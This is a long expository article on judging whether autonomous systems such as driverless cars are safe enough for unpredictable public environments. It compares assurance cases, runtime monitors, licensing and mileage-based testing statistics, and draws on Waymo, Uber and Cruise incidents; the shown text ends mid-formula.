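# Licensing, Massive Testing and Assurance Cases for Autonomous Systems in Unpredictable Environments

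## What has to be shown before an autonomous system is allowed into an unpredictable environment?

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone or an AI agent, is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Before it goes into use, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough, usually its maker and often a public authority as well. They can list nearly everything the system will meet in a closed setting such as a fenced-off warehouse, but not on a public street, where they have to judge from incomplete knowledge. Most proposals for doing so rely on an assurance case (a structured argument from evidence), massive testing, or a license from an authority.

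Two minor collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, show the difficulty. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across a center turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi was carrying riders, and nobody was injured. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces both collisions to the same error. The software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Waymo called the situation rare but did not say whether its engineers had ever considered it. The company began sending corrected software to its fleet nine days after the collisions.

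By that account, nothing on either car had broken. The second car repeated the first car's mistake because both relied on the same software. Unlike one human driver's misjudgment of a towed truck, a flaw in a fleet's software is present in every vehicle until someone changes the code.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. A failure is a departure from specified or implicitly expected behavior. In Phoenix, the badly towed pickup was the hazard and each collision was a failure. A failure rate is the number of failures per hour, mile or demand (an occasion on which the system has to act). They use "assurance" to mean justifying a claim that harmful failures will stay below some stated rate. Making a system more reliable is not enough, because even a much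 improved system may fail too often or at an unknown rate.

The claim must also specify the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers designed the system. Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch writes in *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, a University of York blog post, that if developers cannot argue convincingly that the car is safe in every situation the domain contains, they must shrink the domain until they can. This rule is sound, but it assumes that developers know what the domain contains. For example, defining the domain as Phoenix streets with certain speed limits and weather would not have excluded a pickup being towed.

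Unknown unknowns are hazardous situations that the developers have not thought of, and so have neither designed nor tested for. Burton gives the example of Volvo, which took its automated driving system to Australia in 2017. Volvo had trained the system to recognize deer and elk and to predict their paths, but the system could not handle the movements of kangaroos, which account for 90% of Australian collisions between vehicles and animals. "Unknown" here means unknown to the people who built and tested the system, so a developer can discover some of these hazards by asking more widely. Any Australian driver could have told Volvo about kangaroos, but it is hard to think of anyone who would have suggested the Phoenix pickup.

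### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some of the unpredictability comes from the physical surroundings. Road signs go missing or change design, and the same object looks different in rain and in low sun. Sensors add their own errors, so the software starts from noisy, incomplete data. The pickup was an ordinary object in an orientation that almost never occurs in normal traffic, and there are a great many such combinations.

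Other people are a separate source of unpredictability. Someone in Phoenix towed a truck improperly and then drove on after a collision. Rushby remarks in *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?* that there is no good model of how other road users behave. They also react to the car. A driver who sees it brake may swerve, and the car must then interpret a scene it helped create. Sometimes people override the normal rules. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that in November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Developers can narrow an ODD to exclude snow or fast roads, but they can hardly exclude people from a public street.

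The last source is the system's own software. Driverless cars typically rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its behavior from large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by engineers. As a result, Rushby notes in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, the software has only training data in place of explicit requirements, and its inner workings are opaque. With a conventional program, a reviewer could read the rule for the motion of towed vehicles and notice that it assumed a vehicle travels the way it faces. A learned program may behave as if the same assumption were true without stating it anywhere in its code, so the developers may find out only when a car meets the exception.

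These sources compound one another. Strange scenes do little harm if the software handles them well, and opaque software is fairly safe where every scene resembles its training data. In Phoenix, an odd scene and a careless tow driver coincided with a wrong prediction.

### The three means

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Engineers usually call it a "safety case" when the main claim concerns safety. For the Phoenix cars, the top claim might be that they will not run into a vehicle ahead of them within their ODD. Its subclaims might be that the sensors detect such vehicles, the software predicts their motion well enough, and the brakes act in time. Evidence supports the lowest claims. Rushby, in *Computer Science meets Philosophy*, gives the example of test results, along with evidence that they can be relied on, such as an account of how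 the engineers chose the tests and records confirming that the software in use is the version they tested. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. If the subclaim about motion assumed that vehicles move roughly in the direction they face, a pickup under tow would be a defeater. The pickup is also a hazard, meaning a reason the system could fail, but not every defeater is a hazard. For instance, a flaw in the method of scoring tests undermines the case without directly endangering anyone.

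Massive testing, which engineers also call "collecting miles", means trying to establish safety mainly through a large number of trials, on the road or in simulation. The one real advantage of road testing is that cars that drive far enough will meet situations nobody foresaw, such as the towed pickup. Waymo reported that by February 2024 its cars had covered more than 10 million miles without a driver, and they had been in two collisions with the pickup. Testers have to hope that such situations cause minor damage rather than deaths. Ten million miles is also a short distance for measuring fatal crashes. Human drivers in the United States have about one per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would most likely cover 10 million miles without one.

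Licensing is an authority's permission to carry out certain activities under certain conditions. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) start from the driver's license in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a US defense study that lists unpredictable environments among the chief obstacles to testing. The authority considers the applicant's age, training, road test and record, then grants a limited permission, so a basic license does not cover buses or motorcycles. They stress that a license reflects enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not proof beyond all doubt that the holder is dependable. For machines, the idea takes two forms. An examination license would go to a system that passes a test of competence. A staged license begins narrow, perhaps with quiet streets in daylight, and the authority widens it as evidence accumulates.

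An authority can also withdraw permission. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, 2026, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

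### Evidence, argument and decision

Testing, assurance cases and licenses are different kinds of thing, though people often discuss them as if they were competing products. Testing produces evidence, an assurance case is an argument from evidence, and a license is a decision by an authority. The 10 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by early 2024 were evidence. Anyone who uses those miles to support a forecast about the following year, after a software update and in more cities, is making an argument. Whether the cars may keep carrying passengers is a decision that somebody has to answer for. In a well-run process, the argument is based on the test results and informs the decision.

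Licensing, massive testing and assurance cases conflict when someone offers one of them as sufficient without the others. A company may present its mileage as sufficient proof, but every software update changes the system that drove those miles, so the company still needs to give a reason to expect the record to carry over. Or an authority may license a machine because it passed an examination, without asking whether performance in the examination predicts performance in traffic. Assurance cases can also be overstated. Rushby's main worry about them is confirmation bias, since the people who write the argument want it to succeed and may never show it to a hostile reader or test it with enough driving.

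An authority that licenses a fleet on a long clean record alone is relying on an argument, roughly that the future will resemble the past in every way that matters. Because nobody has written that argument down, nobody can search it for defeaters. This may do no great harm when the risks are small. Bloomfield and Rushby are firm that testing alone cannot support very strong claims, but they accept it for what they call everyday risks. Which risks count as everyday depends on the failure rate that society will tolerate.

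### How safe is safe enough?

Driverless cars are usually measured against human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal crashes per billion miles, and official figures support 10 as a fair round number. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, records 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 11.9 per billion miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 10.2 for the first half of 2026. Both figures count deaths, which slightly outnumber fatal crashes because one crash can kill several people.

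Engineers state safety targets for most other machines as rates per hour. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the speed that Bloomfield and Rushby assume, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours. Ten fatal crashes in that time is one every 3.3 million hours, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Someone who drove for an hour every day would average one fatal crash every 9,000 years or so. An hour of human driving is already very safe, but Americans drive so much that crashes still kill tens of thousands of them a year.

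The standard for airliners is stricter. US rules require that a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, be so unlikely that it is not expected during the entire service life of all aircraft of a given type. A modern type makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is about 300 times rarer than fatal crashes are per hour of human driving. The car figure includes crashes from every cause, while the aircraft figure covers only failures of the aircraft itself, but the gap is large enough that the airliner standard is still stricter.

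Rushby calls "no worse than human drivers" a plausible top claim for a driverless car's assurance case. A car that met this standard would add no deaths, and one twice as safe would save close to 20,000 American lives a year if it replaced all human driving. But the standard depends on which drivers the car is compared with. By Rushby's figures, Sweden has 3.5 road deaths per billion vehicle kilometers and the United States has 7.1, so a car could pass in one country and fail in the other. The average also includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a sober driver would be less safe after switching to a car that only matches it.

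Public acceptance may also require driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, the former chief executive of Volkswagen: "A ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough." Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and Diess thought that even 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that the cars may plausibly have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which reaches or passes the standard for airliners.

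| Standard | Fatal crashes per billion miles | Rate per hour, at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| US human drivers | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 times better | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 times better | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 times better | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Airliners (catastrophic failures) | does not apply | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

(Bloomfield and Rushby round the rate for one fatal crash per billion miles up to "around 10⁻⁷" per hour; the division gives 3 × 10⁻⁸.)

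The multiples of 100 and 1,000 are guesses about how people will react, and one executive's remark is weak evidence for them. But a crash in San Francisco, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, does suggest that matching the average human driver's safety will not be enough for public acceptance. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its license to operate in the city, although the company's poor initial response probably contributed.

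Waymo's troubles in late 2026 are more telling because no one was injured. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, repeats the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo still recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice, because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The cars had entered closed lanes 11 times since the start of October, without a collision. California's regulators acted on the danger to construction workers, a small group whose risk barely affects a crash rate averaged over every mile the fleet drives.

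A safety target therefore has to cover the people whom a particular kind of mistake puts at risk, as well as the overall average. Someone also has to choose a level between the human rate and a rate 1,000 times lower. If testing alone is used to support the claim, a target ten times stricter requires ten times as much failure-free driving.

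## Why do assurance cases run into trouble when the environment cannot be predicted?

An assurance case can support a strict safety claim with less driving than testing alone would need, because it also draws on knowledge of how the car works and what it will encounter on the road. Engineers have much less of this knowledge for a driverless car than they have for an airliner.

### Building a small case

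Suppose the top claim is that a driverless car does not hit pedestrians in its ODD, which covers one city's streets in daylight at up to 30 miles per hour. This claim is too vague to check, so the engineers specify that the car will not strike anyone on foot, in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle if it could have avoided them by braking or steering. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, call this step "concretion". The engineers then split the claim into subclaims small enough to support with evidence, a step called "decomposition".

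| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The car detects every pedestrian near its path in time. | Results on thousands of recorded street scenes |
| 2. It predicts their movements well enough to plan a safe path. | Predictions compared with the real movements of correctly identified pedestrians |
| 3. The brakes and steering carry out the plan. | Track tests and component records |
| 4. The car drives only inside its ODD. | Tests of the software that checks location, light and speed |
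| 5. There is no other way for the car to hit a pedestrian. | A hazard analysis |

In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) treats the two levels of this argument differently. If all five subclaims are true, the top claim must logically be true as well. To accept a subclaim, however, reviewers have to weigh the evidence for it. No number of recorded scenes can prove that the software will detect everyone, so reviewers accept the first subclaim once its evidence passes some threshold.

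A good test score is strong evidence that a system is correct only if a faulty system would probably have scored badly. Rushby illustrates this with made-up probabilities for an "oracle", which is whatever decides if the software passed a test. In this case, it is the set of labels marking where the pedestrians are in each scene. With a correct oracle, a correct system always passes and a faulty one passes 5% of the time, so a correct system is 20 times as likely to pass. With a bad oracle, a correct system passes 50% of the time and a faulty one 30%, so a pass is weak evidence. Reviewers therefore need evidence about the labels too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that another AI system often labels the data used for training, and test labels from the same source could contain the same mistakes.

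### Looking for defeaters

A reviewer might now object that the software could fail to recognize a person crossing the street in an inflatable dinosaur costume. This objection is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that a subclaim (here the first) is false. The engineers can answer it by adding costumes to the tests, but the reviewer may then ask about two people carrying a mattress.

Alternatively, the reviewer finds that the team recorded all its scenes on weekdays in summer. The first subclaim may still be true, but the test results no longer give much reason to believe it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues call this an undercutting defeater. To fix this, the team has to collect better scenes, which requires knowing what appears on the streets and how often.

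In closed workplaces, engineers can also control the environment so that a safety assumption holds. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe a machine that detects workers with an infrared camera. Its safety depends on the easily missed assumption that body heat shows through whatever the workers are wearing. Once somebody notices this, the factory can restrict what people wear, but a city cannot do the same for pedestrians.

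Some defeaters concern how the parts fit together. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and the classification changed so often that the software never determined where she was heading. In the small case, the first subclaim would have held, since the car detected her in time. The evidence for the second would also have seemed sound, because it came only from pedestrians whom the software had already identified correctly. The engineers would need a further subclaim, that the software keeps track of a pedestrian even when its classification is uncertain.

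### Rushby's dilemma

A reviewer can keep raising possible defeaters for a long time, so somebody has to decide when the assurance case is finished. Rushby argues that it must be indefeasible, meaning that the developers and their critics have searched so thoroughly that no defeater remains unanswered and they cannot imagine any new evidence that would change their minds.

He takes the idea from the philosophy of knowledge and illustrates it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes that it is two. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She should have looked for evidence that the clock was running. Similarly, developers may believe that their car can handle people in costumes because it has never hit one. If the car has never encountered anyone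 in a costume, the developers may be in the same position as Alice.

The standard is strict because an overlooked hazard weakens an assurance case more than thin evidence does. A team that ran too few tests can estimate how much less confident it should be, but it cannot make that estimate for a hazard it does not know about.

From here Rushby's argument runs as follows:

1. An assurance case makes a prediction. It is credible only if people can predict both the system and its surroundings, and can learn nearly everything about how the two will behave together.
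2. Conventional aircraft systems meet this condition.
3. A driverless car does not. Its learned software is opaque, and nobody has a good model of other road users.
4. Its developers must therefore either keep indefeasibility and accept much weaker evidence, or abandon it and learn from experience, which for cars means crashes.

The second premise holds partly because regulators enforce it. Engineers understand the flow of air over a wing very well, and pilots and air traffic controllers are trained and disciplined. Even so, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) insists that aircraft systems be deterministic. A single adaptive program could adjust an aircraft's control surfaces from takeoff to cruise, but regulators consider such programs too unpredictable. Manufacturers instead use as many as 30 separately certified control programs, with complex rules for switching between them.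 Carmakers could accept similar limits on their software, but they have no comparable control over what happens on the street.

Rushby would lower the thresholds for evidence but keep indefeasibility, because it requires engineers to try to think of everything. For cars, he accepts the goal of matching human drivers, which he thinks might mean more than 165,000 miles between crashes.

Lowering the threshold does little harm to some subclaims, since fewer brake tests mean only somewhat less confidence in the brakes. But if the evidence is weak for the fifth subclaim, that there is no other way to hit a pedestrian, nobody really knows whether the case has overlooked one. Accepting such weak evidence is very close to abandoning indefeasibility, so the two options differ less than they first appear to. Rushby's choice still preserves the duty to search and a written claim of completeness that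 somebody has to defend. It also supplies the starting confidence for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which combines that confidence with failure-free driving.

### Finding more hazards, or allowing fewer

Rushby argues that the engineers' hazard analysis, a systematic search for things that could go wrong, provides evidence for the fifth subclaim, though critics may object that nobody could ever show that subclaim to be true. The method the engineers used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past are evidence that they found everything. Rushby insists that this is not a trick, and he has a point, because reviewers can challenge a specific claim about a search more easily than a general worry.

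The quality of the evidence depends on the method. In HAZOP, a common method, engineers take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Applied to the car's detection software, this shows that a missing output could mean a missed pedestrian, but it doesn't give engineers the list they need of the circumstances in which the software would miss one. A long record of success with similar machines would help, but driverless cars have a short record, which includes Volvo's failure to anticipate kangaroos. Bloomfield and Rushby add that difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as developers consider more of them. Finding a thousand therefore gives a team little reason to think it has found nearly all of them.

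Developers can also make the environment more predictable by shrinking the operational design domain (ODD). An autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track, for instance, needs no sophisticated perception. Shrinking the ODD is probably the most reliable remedy where it is possible, but it takes away much of a driverless car's usefulness and does not remove the hazards that remain in the smaller domain.

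The argument also depends on the fourth subclaim, that the car drives only inside its ODD. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles a departure from the specified environment. If fog comes down halfway through a trip, the car has to detect that it has left its ODD and respond safely. Software can fairly easily detect departures by measuring speed or location, but detecting fog, or a street closed for a parade, involves the same perception problems that made the engineers narrow the ODD.

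### Monitors and simpler backups

A runtime monitor is a component that watches the system in use and triggers a safer behavior when an assumption fails. It lets engineers check an assumption during operation when they cannot show in advance that it will always hold. In a "simplex" architecture, a sophisticated main system normally drives the car, and a crude but well-understood backup is ready to take over. The monitor hands control to the backup before the car reaches a state the backup could not handle. The safety argument can then rest on the monitor and the backup, with little reliance on the main system.

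It is valuable to keep the monitor simple. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and reviewers put the chance that the monitor contains any relevant fault at 1 in 100. A result that Rushby cites from his work with Bev Littlewood then implies that the two together fail on at most one demand in a million. (Rushby describes the second number as confidence that the monitor is free of faults, but the calculation needs the probability that it has one.) Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two complex systems in this way, because the same strange scene may be too hard for both.

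The small case is appealing because a backup can do an easier job than the main system. An emergency brake that reacts to any solid object ahead does not have to recognize a person, so the dinosaur costume no longer matters. This addresses a hazard that nobody had listed, and none of the other replies does so as well.

A simple emergency brake works only for some collisions, however. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the American Automobile Association found current automatic emergency brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against sideways ones at intersections. A simple brake will also stop hard for a cardboard box that the car could safely drive over. Developers could use a more sophisticated guard that checks every planned maneuver, but it must locate pedestrians to do so. If it relies on the main system's perception software, it will miss any pedestrian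 that software misses. Giving it its own learned perception would leave the engineers with a second opaque system to assure.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining the two, much as nuclear plants do. A plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes when conditions drift, and a simple, highly assured shutdown system. In a car, the middle layer would be a separate AI system dedicated to safety. It might change lanes early to avoid the box, so that the emergency brake would rarely be needed. Weak evidence is good enough for this layer, because the assurance case relies on the layer only to show that emergency stops will be rare. The strong safety claim depends on the brake and covers only the collisions that the brake can prevent.

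Other monitors check the perception software indirectly. One could use a map to predict that a gas station should appear on the left and a mailbox on the right, then raise an alarm if the software detected neither. Detecting them would show that the software was working, but not that it had detected a particular pedestrian. Another monitor could compare the current situation with a record of earlier trouble-free driving and signal when the situation was unfamiliar. Of all the monitors, this one comes closest to detecting an unknown unknown. But city streets always differ from the record in small ways, so the engineers would have to decide how large a difference should stop the car.

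Every monitor also needs something safe to switch to. In aviation this has usually been a person. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, describes the transfer of control to a human as a basis of current safety assurance. That transfer can fail, as it did in 2009 when ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447. The autopilot detected the problem and disconnected as designed, but the pilot stalled the aircraft and everyone on board died. A driverless car has no human driver to take over, but unlike an aircraft in flight, it can usually stop. Stopping can still be dangerous in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

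### Updating the case in operation

Developers can also learn from monitoring that their case is wrong. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement attached to a claim in the case, with a threshold that, if crossed, counts as a violation of the claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car should stay at least one meter away from pedestrians. If one car repeatedly gets closer than that, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, something is probably wrong with the design or the safety case. Engineers call a case "dynamic" when such data is used to revise confidence in it.

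Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, worked through an example with software that detects traffic cones. They express confidence in a claim as three numbers that add up to one. After *r* successes and *s* failures, these are:

- belief: *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief: *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

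In tests before deployment, the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then raised the uncertainty by hand, because the data might not have been good enough to justify such a precise result.

Next they ran the software in a simulated construction zone. A monitor counted a violation whenever the software missed at least half of the nearby cones in a video frame, and it assessed the frames in groups of ten. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of only 0.83 and leave an uncertainty of 0.17, so good driving raised confidence in the claim slowly. Herd and Heinemann made a violation lower confidence immediately because they wanted a prompt warning. Standard Bayesian updating would have counted each violation alongside the earlier results, so a long good record could have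 outweighed it. Operators could respond to a drop in confidence with more human oversight or by retraining the software.

However, the simulator gave the monitor the position of every cone. On a real street the monitor has no such list, and if it relies on the car's own perception, it cannot count the pedestrians that perception missed. Herd and Heinemann also acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning. Connecting monitors to assurance cases is still largely a research task. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists tools for doing so among its goals for future work.

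Unknown unknowns remain a problem even with perfect data. In *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems*, Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge point out that developers of an assurance case cannot model or measure a danger they have not thought of. They propose using machine learning to predict such dangers during operation, but the paper is a research plan and reports no results.

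Indicators can help developers learn from experience with less harm. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, whatever the cause. Leading indicators count warning signs, such as passing too close to a pedestrian, and should catch events like Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes. Developers who track such events can learn from near misses as well as crashes, but only if the new hazard affects something they chose to measure.

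Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd call the remaining doubt "assurance uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about how confident anyone should be that a claim is true. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, restates this doubt as a residual risk that must be acceptable by society's standards. The paper recommends careful monitoring in the field and, in severe cases, grounding the fleet until the developers have dealt with the problem. This is more candid than claiming to have identified every hazard, but someone still has to show that the residual risk is small enough, and the risk from unlisted hazards is the hardest part to estimate.

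### UL 4600 and arguments that fail

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, centers on the safety case. Under the standard, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. The standard also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators (SPIs), so a developer has to keep checking the case after the cars are on the road.

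Older standards typically prescribe the evidence instead. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and people independent of the developers must check 33 of them. UL 4600 sets broader goals and gives developers more choice of evidence. This flexibility suits a new technology but makes the quality of the review more important. Rushby worries about unchallenged arguments, so he would rather turn established standards into template cases than have each developer write one from scratch. A case can also become paperwork that nobody understands, and *Understanding* (2026) predicts that automated drafting will increase this danger.

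A case can meet UL 4600's definition of validity and still be defeasible, because the definition covers only the claims that were written down. The fifth subclaim would need factual support like any other, and the standard cannot provide that support.

Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, collected faulty arguments from real safety cases, mainly for ground vehicles. They examined five common approaches: conformance to a safety standard not written for autonomy, a record of previous use, field testing, simulation and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification). Any of these can contribute useful evidence, but problems arise when a developer rests the whole argument on one of them.

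Adler and Klaes show how relying on conformance to standards can go wrong. Conventional standards prescribe precautions for a given level of risk, on the unstated assumption that safety functions are fairly simple. At the strictest level of one widely used scheme, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Learned models for common classification tasks typically get between one answer in 10 and one in 1,000 wrong, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. The figures are not strictly comparable, since a car can classify the same pedestrian many times, but taking the prescribed precautions clearly does not guarantee that a learned model will achieve the intended failure rate.

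Formal verification has a different gap, because a proof that the car brakes for every pedestrian on its internal map does not protect a pedestrian who never appeared on the map. Kane and colleagues point out that passing a set of tests, simulated or real, shows only that the software is free of the bugs those tests can find. A slightly different situation may expose another bug. They also found widespread confusion between faults and failures, especially when no component has broken and the cause is a gap in the requirements or a departure from the intended environment. The Phoenix collisions also happened without a broken component.

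Arguments from field testing usually depend on the assumption that failures are random and independent from one mile to the next. The second Phoenix collision shows how shared software can make that assumption false.

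## How much testing would be enough, and what does a prior argument add?

If we assume, despite the second Phoenix collision, that fatal crashes are independent and have the same tiny probability in every mile, we can calculate how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safe enough.

Call the highest tolerable rate of fatal crashes *r* per mile. A fleet with exactly this rate has a probability of 1 − *r* of completing a mile without a fatal crash. Its probability of completing *n* miles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). Testers want a distance so long that a fleet this dangerous would probably have had a fatal crash along the way. For a confidence level *C*, they set the probability of a clean record equal to 1 − *C* and solve for the distance:

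*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3. A fleet therefore has to drive, without a fatal crash, three times the distance in which a fleet exactly at the tolerable limit would average one. To show that it matches the human rate of about 10 fatal crashes per billion miles, it needs 300 million miles without one. If the limit is one per billion miles, it needs 3 billion.

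Kalra and Paddock made this argument well known for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, at the 2013 rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and arrived at 275 million miles. To convert miles into years, they imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year.

| Limit on fatal crashes per billion miles | Clean miles for 95% confidence | Years for 100 cars |
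|---|---|---|
| 10 (US human drivers) | 300 million | 14 |
| 1 | 3 billion | 137 |
| 0.1 | 30 billion | 1,370 |
| 0.01 | 300 billion | 13,700 |

Kalra and Paddock knew of no fleet as large as 100 cars. Waymo's 4,488 cars, driven as continuously, could cover 300 million miles in under four months, though 300 billion would take about 300 years. But that fleet is already in public service, so the public would bear the risk the test was meant to measure.

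Good cars can also fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers averages 1.5 fatal crashes in 300 million miles, so its chance of having none is only 22%. Even a fleet ten times as safe fails about one time in four.

### Crashes and updates during the test

The test can continue after one fatal crash, but it must be extended to a distance over which a barely tolerable fleet would probably have at least two. The chance that such a fleet has no more than one is (1 + *rn*)e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 4.74. At the human rate, that means about 474 million miles instead of 300 million, or eight more years for the 100 cars.

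The testers must also plan for a possible fatal crash before they start. If they plan on 300 million miles and extend the test only because somebody died, a barely tolerable fleet gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Kalra and Paddock expected real fleets to have crashes, so they also calculated how far a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive to show the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at 95% confidence, the fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with 100 cars. Injuries are much easier to measure because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles, which take two months, are enough to show that a fleet is no worse. A company can therefore learn fairly soon whether its cars injure fewer people,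 but it cannot assume that deaths have fallen in the same proportion, because severe crashes may have different causes from mild ones.

A software update may undermine the calculation more than a crash does, because the miles already driven were driven by the old version. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) lists this first among the limits of the RAND calculation. If a company updates its software weekly and every update resets the count to zero, each version has to cover 300 million miles in a week, which would take more than 70,000 cars driving nonstop.

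Counting all the earlier miles in full is no better, since it assumes the update did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. A change that fixes how a car handles towed pickups could make it worse at something else. The company therefore needs either a long run without failures on the new version or a separate reason to believe the change was harmless.

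Software usually improves as engineers correct it, so companies might instead use that trend to forecast reliability. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) did this with 51 months of data on Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. They fitted several forecasting models, corrected each for its past errors, and put the median distance to the next disengagement at roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. The latest update may have broken the trend, and the models cannot reflect this until the next failure. Disengagements may also become rarer because drivers come to trust the car too much.

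Reliability also improves more slowly as testing goes on. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time to the next failure was 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. It took almost 12 times as much total running time to increase the estimate less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting each one removes less risk.

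### What the rule takes for granted

The rule gives a valid failure rate only if the test follows the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose a barely tolerable fleet has all its fatal crashes on rainy nights, which make up 2% of its driving in service. If they make up only 1% of the test, the fleet will average 1.5 fatal crashes in 300 million miles instead of 3, and its chance of passing will rise from 5% to 22%.

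Testers who seek out difficult situations find faults faster, but they cannot calculate a failure rate unless they know how much harder the test was than ordinary driving. Testing with ordinary driving in the intended city avoids this problem, but only until the company moves to another city.

Testers also have to recognize failures when they occur. Fatal crashes are obvious, but counts of missed pedestrians or near misses depend on the accuracy of the sensors and labels used to produce them. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that official statistics for human drivers omit a quarter of injuries, so a carefully monitored fleet can look worse than human drivers because it reports a larger share of its injuries.

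Finally, test results predict later performance only if future conditions resemble those of the test. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this can fail because of gradual changes inside the system, such as data building up in its memory, or growing exposure to attackers. The standard of comparison can also change. The death rate on American roads fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the drivers a fleet is compared with may be safer by the end of a 14-year test.

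### Why a clean record predicts so little

Even when all these assumptions hold, a clean record is a poor guide to a long future. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Starting from no preference among the possible failure rates, they calculated the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing:

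*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

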